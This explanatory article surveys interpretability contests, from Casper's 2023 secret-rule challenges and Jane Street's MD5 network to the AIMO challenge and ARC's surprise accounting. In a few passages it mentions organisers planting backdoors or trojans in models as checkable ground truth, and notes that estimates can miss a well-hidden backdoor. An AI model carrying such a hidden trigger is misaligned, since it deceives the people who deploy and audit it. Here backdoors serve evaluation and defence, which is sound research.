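# Interpretability contests: from toy networks to frontier models

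## What an interpretability contest is, and what changes with model size

In an interpretability contest, organisers give solvers a trained neural network and ask them to work out what it computes, or to predict something about its behaviour from its internal workings. The organisers hold the answer back until the entries are in. Early contests used networks small enough for one person to study in full. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper looks back on two such puzzles that he set in 2023. Organisers have since applied the format to language models. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, included the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Interpretability Challenge in its competition programme. The challenge concerns models that solve olympiad-level mathematics problems.

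Most of these contests grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its weights and activations carry out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as reverse engineering, ideally down to a description as explicit as pseudocode. White-box methods use a network's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs.

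### Networks and what researchers look for in them

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 0.5 and −2 that receives the inputs 3 and 1 gets a sum of −0.5 and outputs 0; if the first input rises to 5, it outputs 0.5. The network computes these outputs, called activations, anew for each input, but its weights, also called parameters, stay the same. A finished network needs interpreting because no programmer chooses its weights; an automatic training procedure sets them by making small adjustments that reduce the network's errors on examples.

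Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer updates these lists twice. In the first update, each attention head computes, for every token, how relevant each earlier token is, and brings over information from those tokens in proportion to their relevance. In the second, a block of ordinary neurons processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

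A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, for example that a text is in French. Bereska and Gavves also require that a feature have no simpler independent parts. A single neuron may respond to more than one feature, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Researchers therefore often look for features as directions in activation space, which are patterns of activation across many neurons.

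A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation. In a language model, for example, one attention head might locate an earlier mention of a name, and a head in a later layer might copy that name to the output. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off a part, or replacing its activations with those from a different input, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

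Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a network can use those, with some interference between features. Bereska and Gavves present a toy model of superposition (a toy model is a network small enough to study whole, usually trained on one artificial task). Their model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and rebuilds the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. The network can fit more features when each one is rarer in the data, and their illustration shows five features in two dimensions.

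A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network used to undo superposition. It represents activations with a few features from a large learned dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from those features. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. A person or another AI model then labels a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a network of three neurons whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] when the subject is cats. That list defines a cat direction, and the probe measures how closely new activations line up with it. A good match is evidence that the information is present in the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses it.

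### The parts of a contest

Every contest needs a network, an answer that somebody can check, a scoring rule, terms of access and compute, and rules about permitted tools.

Organisers of small puzzles usually train the network themselves. Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, has used networks that count the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten or find the largest number in a list. The AIMO contest instead uses existing models, the strongest entries from a separate maths problem-solving competition.

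Organisers score entries against the ground truth, an answer they know independently. For a toy network, this can be the rule the organiser wrote to generate the training data. Nobody wrote a comparable rule for a language model, but organisers can train in a planted behaviour, such as a backdoor (or trojan), which appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They can also ask about something they can measure, as Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) do in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. They take a problem that a model has solved, generate many variants, for instance with different side lengths for a triangle, and record whether the model fails on most of them. Solvers have to predict from the original problem and the model whether the model's success is robust or brittle.

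A contest's scoring depends on the kind of answer it requires. Casper asked for the pseudocode of a secret rule and a mechanistic explanation, and judged the entries himself. Štefánik and colleagues ask for a yes or a no and score the fraction of correct verdicts on the hidden cases, where guessing would get about half right. Casper distinguishes three general ways to test an interpretability tool, and a contest could use any of them. The tool's users can make new predictions about how a system will handle interesting inputs, control the system through targeted changes to its parameters, or replace it with a simpler equivalent that they have reverse engineered. Prediction is the easiest to score automatically and requires the least explanation from the solver.

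Contests differ in how much access solvers have to the network. Jane Street, a trading firm, notes in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* that many machine-learning puzzles give solvers a black box. Its own puzzle gave them the complete specification, "weights and all". Full access to a toy network costs almost nothing, and the Bau Lab supplies the weights along with a starter notebook. When a network has billions of parameters, even solvers who have the weights need expensive hardware to use them. Teams in the AIMO contest may apply for up to 10,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, and each finished entry gets one hour per problem on a machine with eight processors.

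Štefánik and colleagues let solvers use weights, activations, token probabilities and any black-box statistics. They forbid extra labelled data for the kinds of change applied in the final test, because a team could otherwise train directly on the scoring procedure. Entries do not have to explain anything mechanistically, so one could win without examining the model's internals if it predicted well enough. The organisers write that such a result would be worth knowing.

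A standing benchmark is a fixed set of tests that researchers can run at any time, often with public answers. InterpBench, for example, is a collection of small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. A contest adds a deadline, rivals and a hidden answer. Submissions to the AIMO contest are due to close in October 2026, with a concluding workshop in December. The organisers keep 30 unpublished problems on their own servers, where entries run without an internet connection. They also limit the number of submissions, because every score on a live leaderboard reveals a little about the hidden labels. In practice, contests and benchmarks overlap, and the AIMO organisers plan to leave an open benchmark behind. Casper hoped in 2023 that benchmarks would give interpretability researchers feedback, make their goals concrete and coordinate their efforts, as they had in computer vision and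 language processing, but he also warned against overfitting to them.

### Why a hidden answer

Interpretability researchers usually choose the model and behaviour they study. Casper called much of this work "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. A method may look powerful when its inventors choose where to apply it, and published successes reveal little about how often it fails elsewhere. Casper's remedy was to let someone else choose the problem. Three years later, Štefánik and colleagues made the related complaint that much current work still consists of compelling case studies that are hard to compare or generalise.

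Standard interpretability tools have also produced convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using the usual statistical procedure of the time. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with every weight set at random. A simple probe on the network's activations, tested on 300 sentences from film reviews, still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive or negative, probably because even random weights pass on some information about the input words, which the probe learns to use. The paper also cites other groups that found apparently meaningful SAE features in random transformers and circuit-style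 explanations for random networks.

An obvious safeguard is to repeat every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and count only the difference. For probes, this removes some false findings and shrinks many others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a low bar, though, because it leaves a harder problem unsolved. Several incompatible explanations of a trained network can fit the same evidence equally well, sometimes because the network has redundant pathways. If two pathways can each produce a behaviour alone, a researcher who switches one off may see no change and wrongly conclude that it played no part.

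Labels can mislead in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten reports that researchers took one SAE feature to mean "God" and later saw that it could activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no visible connection. A reader who saw only the best examples would have had no reason to doubt the label.

A hidden answer helps because the solver cannot adjust the explanation to fit it. Someone who has misread the network will usually give a wrong rule or prediction and score badly. But a solver can also find the correct answer without understanding the mechanism. Casper had published a hint with one of his puzzles, and one person used it to find the secret rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic analysis. Organizers who want to credit an explanation have to check it as well as the answer, or choose questions that black-box methods answer badly.

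### From 432 parameters to a trillion

At the small end of the range, *AlgZoo*, a collection that the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes a network with 432 parameters. The network finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten, and ARC's researchers have not fully understood it. In the middle of the range, Štefánik and colleagues tested their first baseline methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (anyone can download and inspect its parameters) with about 8 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, are larger still. A modern AI has trillions of connections, according to Astral Codex Ten. A person who looked at one parameter per second would need about seven minutes for the first network, some 250 years for the second, and more than 30,000 years for a model with a trillion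 parameters.

Researchers disagree about which of these sizes to work on. ARC thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand a model with a few hundred parameters. Casper drew nearly the opposite lesson from his own puzzles. He wrote that future challenges should not be toy problems, because a field that sticks to those may never produce methods that keep up with AI as engineers use it. A commenter on his post replied that small problems are open to more people, take fewer resources to iterate on and isolate one difficulty at a time.

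ARC's argument is strong if a contest asks for a complete account of the network. It is much weaker if the contest asks for one reliable prediction, such as whether a model will still solve a problem when its numbers change. A solver might make that prediction without understanding most of the network. But the small puzzles mostly ask for the whole algorithm, so they give little guidance about who would do well at making such predictions.

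Model size also affects other parts of a contest. Because training an SAE on a very large model is expensive, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a separate track for models below 10 billion parameters, next to a main track with no limit. Many frontier models' developers do not release the weights, so outsiders have black-box access at best. Analysis by hand, the main method for the early puzzles, would take more expert hours than any team has for a network with billions of weights.

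Two questions follow: which parts of a contest, from the hidden answer to the methods of analysis, still work when the networks are large language models instead of toy networks, and whether AI systems can take over some of the solvers' work. These systems could be narrow ones trained only to read another network's activations, or general AI agents that run the whole investigation.

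## Small networks with a secret rule

Casper set his two challenges in February 2023. For each one, he invented a rule that labels every input 0 or 1, trained a small network on those labels, and published the network without the rule. One network was an image classifier, and the other was a one-layer transformer that classified pairs of numbers.

To win, a solver had to be the first to send in the rule as a short program, along with a mechanistic explanation of the network and evidence for it. Solvers could use any interpretability tool, or even find the rule by other means, as long as they then showed how the network implemented it. Casper and another interpretability researcher, Neel Nanda, offered a $1,500 prize for charity across the two challenges.

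Neither network followed its rule perfectly. The classifier was right on 95.58% of test images, and the transformer on 97.27% of the pairs it had not seen in training. Casper left these errors in on purpose, because networks in practice rarely learn an exact and elegant program. Several people who contacted him got stuck. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges in May 2023, and needed about 24 working hours to find the main answer to each.

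### The image classifier

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Casper replaced the usual labels with 0 for about half the images and 1 for the other half. Even ordinary MNIST networks are hard to explain. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neurons looked inscrutable as soon as the networks had a single hidden layer, and the researchers eventually turned to language models.

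The secret rule used the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels in two images. Casper chose one image, a handwritten 1, as a template. Images at a small or large distance from the template got the label 1, and images at a medium distance got the label 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started at the output and worked backwards. They plotted the activations of the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons, along the two directions of greatest variation. The images formed a V, with those the network labelled 0 at the corner and the rest along the two arms. For each neuron, they then generated an artificial image that activates it strongly. Many of these images looked like a 1, and many others like the photographic negative of a 1.

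Casper's published hint was the template. When the pair placed it on their plot, it was the farthest point along one arm, and its negative fell on the other arm. They concluded that the layer contains 48 detectors, which respond to images resembling the template, and 31 anti-detectors, which respond to images resembling its negative. Activity in either group pushes the output towards 1, and the default output is 0. The other 121 neurons do nothing useful.

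Their version of the rule looked different from Casper's. They multiplied each pixel of an image by the matching template pixel minus one half, added up the products, and predicted a 0 if the total fell within a middle band. This agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. A little algebra shows why it is nearly the same rule. Let x be the brightness of an image pixel, between 0 and 1, and let t be the brightness of the template pixel, either 0 or 1. Then

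|x − t| = t − 2x(t − ½).

Summed over all pixels, the L1 distance equals a fixed number minus twice the pair's score, so a middle band of distances corresponds to a middle band of scores. This relation fails only where the template has grey pixels, such as at the edges of a pen stroke.

The pair then tested the explanation by switching off neurons. Setting neurons to zero gave misleading results because zero was not the anti-detectors' resting level, so the pair instead set each neuron to its lowest value on the dataset. With the anti-detectors switched off, the network did no better than chance on images resembling the negative but was almost unaffected on images resembling the template. Switching off the detectors had the opposite effect.

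They also used causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever their hypothesis implies that the swap should not matter. For example, if a neuron only detects a template, swapping its activations between two images that don't resemble the template should make no difference. When the pair simultaneously made every swap that their account allowed, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

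Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted giving the hint but was confident that the pair would have managed without it. This is plausible because the shapes of a 1 had already appeared in the generated images. But the hint gave them the exact template at a decisive step, so the result is weaker evidence about what solvers can recover from weights alone.

### The transformer

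The transformer takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and outputs a 0 or a 1. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the training data covered half of them. The rule, which Casper published after the contest, keeps a running total z that starts at zero:

- If x² is less than 200√y, add 3.
- If y² is less than 600√x, subtract 2.
- Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
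- If y is less than 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.
- The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

When x = 30, its square is 900, and 200√y first passes 900 at y = 21. Since 30^1.5 is about 164.3, and 164 leaves a remainder of 4, the third step contributes −1. At y = 20 the total is −2 − 1 = −3 and the label is 0. At y = 21 the total is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and the label is 1.

Heimersheim posted the pair's solution on 25 May as StefanHex, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). The pair first froze every attention head's pattern at its average, and the network still gave the same answer on 92.9% of inputs. They therefore treated the variation in attention as close to noise and analysed the frozen network, which is much simpler. In that network, the input to the block of ordinary neurons is the sum of a constant list of numbers, a list that depends only on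 x and a list that depends only on y.

Only two directions in those lists mattered much for the answer. For each direction, the network in effect has one table with an entry for every x and another with an entry for every y. It adds the entries for the given x and y and compares the sum with a threshold. If both sums pass, the block of neurons produces a 1, and otherwise a 0. This description matched 97.9% of the frozen network's answers and 91.5% of the original network's. Under causal scrubbing of the part after the attention heads, the original network's accuracy on all pairs fell from 98.6% to 94.1%.

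The pair never found Casper's rule, and they argued that nobody could expect to read it off the weights. The tables record the shapes of the regions that the rule produces, but contain no squares, roots or remainders. They thought the network had memorised the training examples in compressed form and labelled new pairs by interpolating between them. They did not count missing the rule as a failure, because they had set out to learn what the network does.

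Casper had asked for the program and could have refused the entry, but he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk" because he found the explanation thorough and doubted that anyone could do much better. He still wondered why the network had learned the irregular horizontal bars from the remainder step so well when it made its mistakes near the curved boundaries between regions.

Some researchers hope that trained networks contain neat programs, and Casper also took the transformer as a counterexample to that. He expected little progress from attempts to understand larger networks thoroughly if those networks mostly interpolate. One toy network can refute the claim that every network learns a neat program, but it can't show that most don't, and his own image classifier had learned something very close to its rule. The transformer's task was also unusual, because he had assembled its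 rule from arbitrary pieces. A network gains little from finding such a rule when interpolation already gets 97% of new cases right.

### A second explanation of the same network

A later analysis, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, argues that the transformer contains a coherent algorithm. Its author arranges the labels in a grid with a row for each x. Every row follows one of six patterns: all 0, all 1, or one or two switches between them, starting from either label. A program could reproduce the whole grid by storing each row's pattern and the values of y at which the label switches. According to the analysis, the network approximates such a program by adding together a few simple operations, such as pushing the right-hand part of a row towards 0.

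The author found neurons that carry out these operations. Four of the 1,024 neurons reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers when the author switched off the rest. The author chose these four deliberately, so the result shows that a very small mechanism can be enough, but is weaker evidence that the network normally relies on it. Larger groups of neurons showed the same patterns.

The attention heads also matter more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought. Freezing all eight heads gives the 92.9% agreement they reported, but freezing all except heads 2 and 4 raises it to 98.9%. A probe on the activations just after the attention step recovered x every time but y only 78% of the time. This suggests an answer to Casper's open question. The remainder step depends on x alone, so a network with full information about x can store its effect row by row. The network also needs the exact value of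 y to place a curved boundary correctly, and much of that information is missing.

Casper found the case compelling and gave another $500 to charity as a prize. He also noted how different the two accounts of the same network were. They are partly compatible, since a table of row patterns is still a table, but neither recovers the formula. The author later suggested that the network might combine them, using row patterns as its algorithm and interpolating only to place the switches.

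The author pointed out that if the row-by-row account is right and the earlier one is wrong, then a wrong explanation passed causal scrubbing, a method for checking explanations. As an independent check, the author set a transformer's weights by hand to follow a similar mechanism, and it reproduced Casper's labels perfectly. This shows that such a mechanism can do the task, but the trained network might still do it in another way.

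### The rule as an answer key

A network can learn a different computation from the rule that the organiser used to make its training data, so the secret rule is an imperfect answer key. A solver who describes the network faithfully may never find the rule, as happened with the transformer. With the image classifier, one person found the rule from Casper's hint alone, without describing how the network worked.

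A correct rule can still predict the network's answers very well. Casper's formula matches the transformer's answer on 98.6% of pairs, because that is how often the transformer is right. The tables and thresholds that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn derived from the frozen network match on 91.5%. They wrote that they did not expect the original rule to improve their predictions of the network's behaviour, but these figures suggest that it would have. However, the rule cannot predict where the network makes mistakes, and a good account of the mechanism might. An organiser who cares about mechanisms would therefore learn most from the inputs on which the rule and the network disagree, of which the transformer has only about 180.

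### Monthly puzzles

Another way around the problem is to publish the rule and ask only how the network carries it out. Callum McDougall did this in a series of puzzles for ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) includes networks that find the first unrepeated character in a string, add numbers and decode a Caesar cipher. The puzzles were meant mainly as practice with standard tools. McDougall credited the best explanation received during the month, whether or not it came first, and sometimes gave hints.

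The October 2023 puzzle, posted as *Mech Interp Challenge*, used a transformer with one layer and two attention heads that sorts a list. The model receives the unsorted list, a separator and the sorted list so far, and predicts the next element. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which studies the same kind of model, restates McDougall's solution in terms of two parts of an attention head. One part determines which token the head attends to, and the other determines what the head does with that token. At each number, the head attends to the smallest larger number in the list and copies it to the output. For the list 11, 2, 5, 0, 3, 9, a head at 3 attends to 5, and the network outputs 5.

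The best entry that month found that when three numbers lie close together, the head at the lowest one often attends to the highest and skips the middle one, but the network still gives the right answer. The head's copying is slightly imprecise, so attention to the highest number also raises the middle one's score. Attention to the middle number raises its own score a lot and lowers the highest one's a little, so the network can still output the middle number. The network makes mistakes on lists with large gaps between neighbours, which were rare in its training data.

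In 2026 David Bau's research group, Bau Lab, revived the format, crediting McDougall's series as the inspiration. In the lab's April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), solvers had to explain how two transformers find the largest number in a list. The May puzzle, *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), used a two-layer transformer with 9,600 parameters and no neurons outside its attention heads. Given ten letters from a to j, the model predicts how many distinct letters appear. Solvers had until the end of the month to submit a notebook with their reasoning and labelled plots. The lab then took a summer break and planned to return in September.

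A person would probably program the counting task with one procedure for all ten letters. One solver's write-up, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, describes four separate mechanisms, each read out by a different head in the second layer:

| Letters | How the network counts them |
|---|---|
| b | A second-layer head attends to b if it is present and otherwise to a marker at the start of the sequence. |
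| f | Another head does the same for f, with g, d and h as the fallback. |
| a, d, g, h | Each first-layer head leaves a trace of one of these letters at most later positions. A second-layer head reads the accumulated traces near the end. |
| c, e, i, j | Each first-layer head writes one of these letters into the position where the answer will appear. This weakens that position's attention to the start marker, which favours low counts. |

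The network adds these contributions together. In the sequence b a a h c c b a h c, the letter b contributes one, a and h together contribute two, and c contributes one, for a total of four. The solver tested this division of letters among heads by replacing the output of one second-layer head at a time with its average. Accuracy fell to zero on sequences that contained that head's letters and stayed at 100% on sequences without them. The solver designed these tests, but a wrong explanation would easily have failed them. They also show that knowing the rule "count the distinct symbols" explains little about how the network works inside.

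Somebody still has to read and judge such a notebook. In *Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Acelas tried to avoid this by setting tasks that a computer can score on held-out data. In one challenge, solvers had to set the weights of a disabled attention head by hand to repair a network that recognises palindromes. In another, they could run a network on sequences of up to 9 tokens and had to predict its output on sequences of 24, where it performs a related but different task. In a third, they looked for five planted patterns that change a network's behaviour on fewer than one input in 100,000, a task similar to the backdoor contests on language models but on a smaller scale.

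Because scoring was automatic, Acelas needed rules to stop solvers from succeeding without understanding the networks. He forbade them to repair the palindrome network by further training, or to find the planted patterns by running huge numbers of inputs. He admitted that the limit on inputs was hard to define and suggested no more than about a thousand at a time. He had made only preliminary attempts at the extrapolation and hidden-pattern challenges, and warned that they might be impossible with the tools available.

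### Jane Street's hand-built network

In February 2025, Jane Street published a network that had not been trained. A designer had set every weight by hand, so the network computes exactly the intended rule. It takes a short text and returns a number, which is 0 for the sample input "vegetable dog" and for nearly everything else. Jane Street did not tell solvers what to look for, but suggested starting with the last two layers.

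Jane Street's account follows a university student named Alex. He saw that all the weights were whole numbers and that the second-to-last layer had three nearly identical groups of 16 neurons. Together with the final layer, each set of three computes

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

where v is a number from earlier in the network and x is a fixed number stored in the weights. Suppose that x is 100. If v is also 100, the terms are 0, 0 and 1, and the result is 1. If v is 103, they are 2, −6 and 4, which cancel. If v is 98, all three are 0. For whole numbers, then, the expression is 1 when v equals x and 0 otherwise. The final layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the network outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match. Alex could read the 16 target numbers directly from the weights. What he needed was a text that would produce them.

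He first tried to trace the remaining layers by hand, but found too much structure to follow. He then gave the problem to an integer programming solver, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. ReLUs are not linear, but he could represent each one with an extra variable recording whether its input was negative. The solver ran without finishing.

Alex then shrank the network without changing what it computes. A neuron that only copies one earlier neuron can be merged with it. If all the weights into a neuron are positive, its sum never goes below zero, so its ReLU has no effect and can be removed. Two neurons in the same layer with identical inputs can also be merged. Repeating such steps cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.

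He next worked out the largest value each node could reach and found that many could only be 0 or 1. That let him switch to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver started with 200,000 variables, reduced them to 20,000 after a day, and then made no further progress.

Alex reasoned that the designer had meant the puzzle to be solvable and interesting. Since it was still hard to solve by search, he thought it might contain a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. One example is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The layer widths repeated the same pattern 32 times, and ChatGPT told him that common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. To identify the function, he fed texts into the network and compared the numbers in the second-to-last layer with hashes he had computed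 separately. They matched MD5, an old and widely used hash function with a 16-byte output.

The match did not prove that the network computed MD5, and it failed on inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex spent two days investigating. He assigned the network's neurons to MD5's variables and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which encode the length of the text. A length of 384 bits should appear as the bytes 128 and 1, since 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stored 384 in a single place. He hoped the fault might make the hash reversible, but it did not. When he wrote to Jane Street, the firm told him the bug was an accident.

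The remaining step was to search through likely texts. The puzzle's description and code contained small hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried a list of the 10,000 most common words, which gives 100 million pairs, and found nothing, but a longer list produced the answer.

Reading the weights gave Alex the equality check and the target hash, which he needed before he could search for an answer. He guessed that the network computed a hash function by reasoning about what a puzzle designer would do, then confirmed it was MD5 by comparing outputs. He also guessed the form of the answer from what the designer probably intended, with help from the hints. Tracing the bug was the most detailed mechanistic work, but it contributed nothing to the answer. Identifying MD5 let solvers replace the network with a much faster program, and one solver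 put the speedup at about a thousandfold.

A solver cannot reason about a designer in this way when the network was trained, because nobody chose the weights with a reader in mind. The network's computation also might not match any algorithm a chatbot could suggest from a description of the layers.

### A network in pieces

Jane Street's sequel used a trained network, which the firm split into 97 layers and shuffled. Solvers were asked to put the layers back in order, using 10,000 rows of data with the original network's predictions. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026) describes a full solution, and a shorter web version with the same title claims that it was the first.

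The network consists of 48 blocks and a final layer. Each block has an input layer and an output layer, and adds a small correction to the numbers passing through it:

Block(x) = x + W_out·ReLU(W_in·x + b_in) + b_out.

The solver has to match each input layer with its output layer and then put the 48 blocks in order. There are about 10^122 possible arrangements, far too many to try.

For the matching, Park trained a fresh network of the same design and looked for regularities. In a correctly matched block, the product W_out·W_in had clearly negative numbers along its diagonal. Park traces this to a condition that keeps training stable, namely that a block should on average neither stretch nor shrink small changes in its input. Write J for the matrix that describes how the correction responds to such changes, and I for the identity matrix. The condition is that (I + J)ᵀ(I + J) averages to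 I. Multiplying out and adding up the diagonal entries (the trace, tr) gives

2·E[tr J] = −E[‖J‖²],

where E stands for the average over inputs and ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. If each ReLU is active half the time, the average of tr J is half the trace of W_out·W_in, and that trace must therefore be negative. Layers from different blocks have no reason to show this pattern. Park divided the size of the trace by the overall size of the matrix, and got at least 1.76 for every correct pair and at most 0.58 for every wrong one.

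Ordering the blocks took less theory. Blocks later in a trained network tend to make larger corrections, so Park sorted them by the size of their output weights as a first guess. A simple program then went through the sequence repeatedly, swapping neighbouring blocks whenever that brought the predictions closer to the original ones, until no swap helped. After 72 swaps the error was zero. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) describes another solver's method, which runs in three and a half minutes on a small desktop computer. That solver used the AI coding agent Claude Code extensively to develop it, with web search turned off.

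Solutions to this puzzle are much easier to check than solutions to Casper's challenges. Only one order is correct, and solvers can confirm it without a judge because it gives zero error. But solvers can learn very little from the order about what the network computes. Park also tried unsuccessfully to work out what the 48 input measurements stood for, and suspected that the data might be synthetic.

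## Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Casper's transformer had learned something other than his secret rule, so the rule was a poor answer key. He also had to read each explanation and decide whether it was good enough. ARC scores explanations without a secret rule or a judge. An explanation has to give an estimate, calculated from the weights, of a number such as the network's accuracy. Anyone can then run the network many times to measure that number and see how far off the estimate was.

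ARC calls the calculated number a mechanistic estimate. A mechanistic estimate comes from deductive reasoning about the network's structure, whereas an estimate from sampling generalizes from individual examples. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, if a network has to choose among ten positions, someone who has never looked at its weights might estimate its accuracy at 10%.

An organiser can get this kind of answer key for any network they can run, including a language model whose algorithm nobody knows. The exception is very rare behaviour, which is also where a calculation from the weights would be most useful. If a model misbehaves once in a trillion inputs, running it will not reveal the true rate.

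### Error, compute and surprise

ARC's more practical measure compares the error of an estimate with the computation spent on it. The baseline is random sampling. If a network's true accuracy is p and someone tests it on N random inputs, the expected squared error of the measured accuracy is p(1 − p)/N. For an accuracy of 95.3% and 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.0000045, so the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points. Halving the typical error takes four times as many inputs.

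The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, for any compute budget, some mechanistic estimation procedure has a mean squared error at least as low as that of random sampling, provided the procedure receives suitable advice about the network. ARC compares average errors over many networks because a single estimate could be close by luck.

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, is closer to the everyday idea of an explanation. It counts how surprising the network's behaviour remains for someone who has the explanation, and adds a charge for everything in the explanation that "just worked out" for no apparent reason:

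total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both parts are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies the formula to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, and the total surprise falls as an observer notices more of its structure:

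| What the observer has noticed | Explanation (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so after the first observation each of the 256 results carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise. The last observation removes the remaining surprise because it shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, and "A or not A" is always true.

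ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. It accepts a lookup table as an explanation unless another explanation has a lower total surprise. This rule matters for a network like Casper's transformer, whose two rival explanations could be compared by adding up the bits for each.

ARC uses estimates rather than proofs. A proof about a network's accuracy has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between its parts, including incidental ones, and for a large network the guarantee becomes too loose to be useful. ARC assumes that a network has no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, and revises the estimate if more turns up. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. But an estimate can be badly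 wrong if the search missed something important, such as a well-hidden backdoor.

### AlgZoo

AlgZoo contains trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in four families that each perform a different task. ARC has spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A recurrent network reads the list one number at a time and keeps a few numbers, called the hidden state, as its memory. For a list x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ and a hidden state h of d numbers, it computes

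h₀ = 0,

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh·hₜ + W_hi·xₜ) for t = 0, …, n − 1,

logits = W_oh·hₙ.

The network gives each position in the list a score, called a logit, and its answer is the position with the highest score. The three weight matrices have d², d and nd entries. ARC wants to explain the network's accuracy on lists of numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has d = 2 and n = 2, which makes 10 parameters. In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC also set the weights of such a network by hand, and that version is always right. One of its neurons computes ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other computes ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the list 3, 5 these are 2 and 0, and the output weights turn them into the scores 2 and −2. The first position has the higher score, so the network picks the 3.

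The trained network does almost the same. Let Δ be its second score minus its first. If the inputs are the two axes of a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and in each wedge

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

with positive a₀ and a₁ that differ from wedge to wedge. The network is right if Δ is negative whenever x₁ is larger and positive whenever x₀ is larger. In four wedges, the relative size of a₀ and a₁ guarantees this. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the line where the network changes its answer nearly coincides with the correct line, x₀ = x₁.

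The error rate follows from the angle between the two lines, which is about half of 1/2,048 radians. The gap lies on both sides of the origin, so the network gets inputs wrong across about 1/2,048 radians out of the full 2π. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the predicted error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the rate as accurately.

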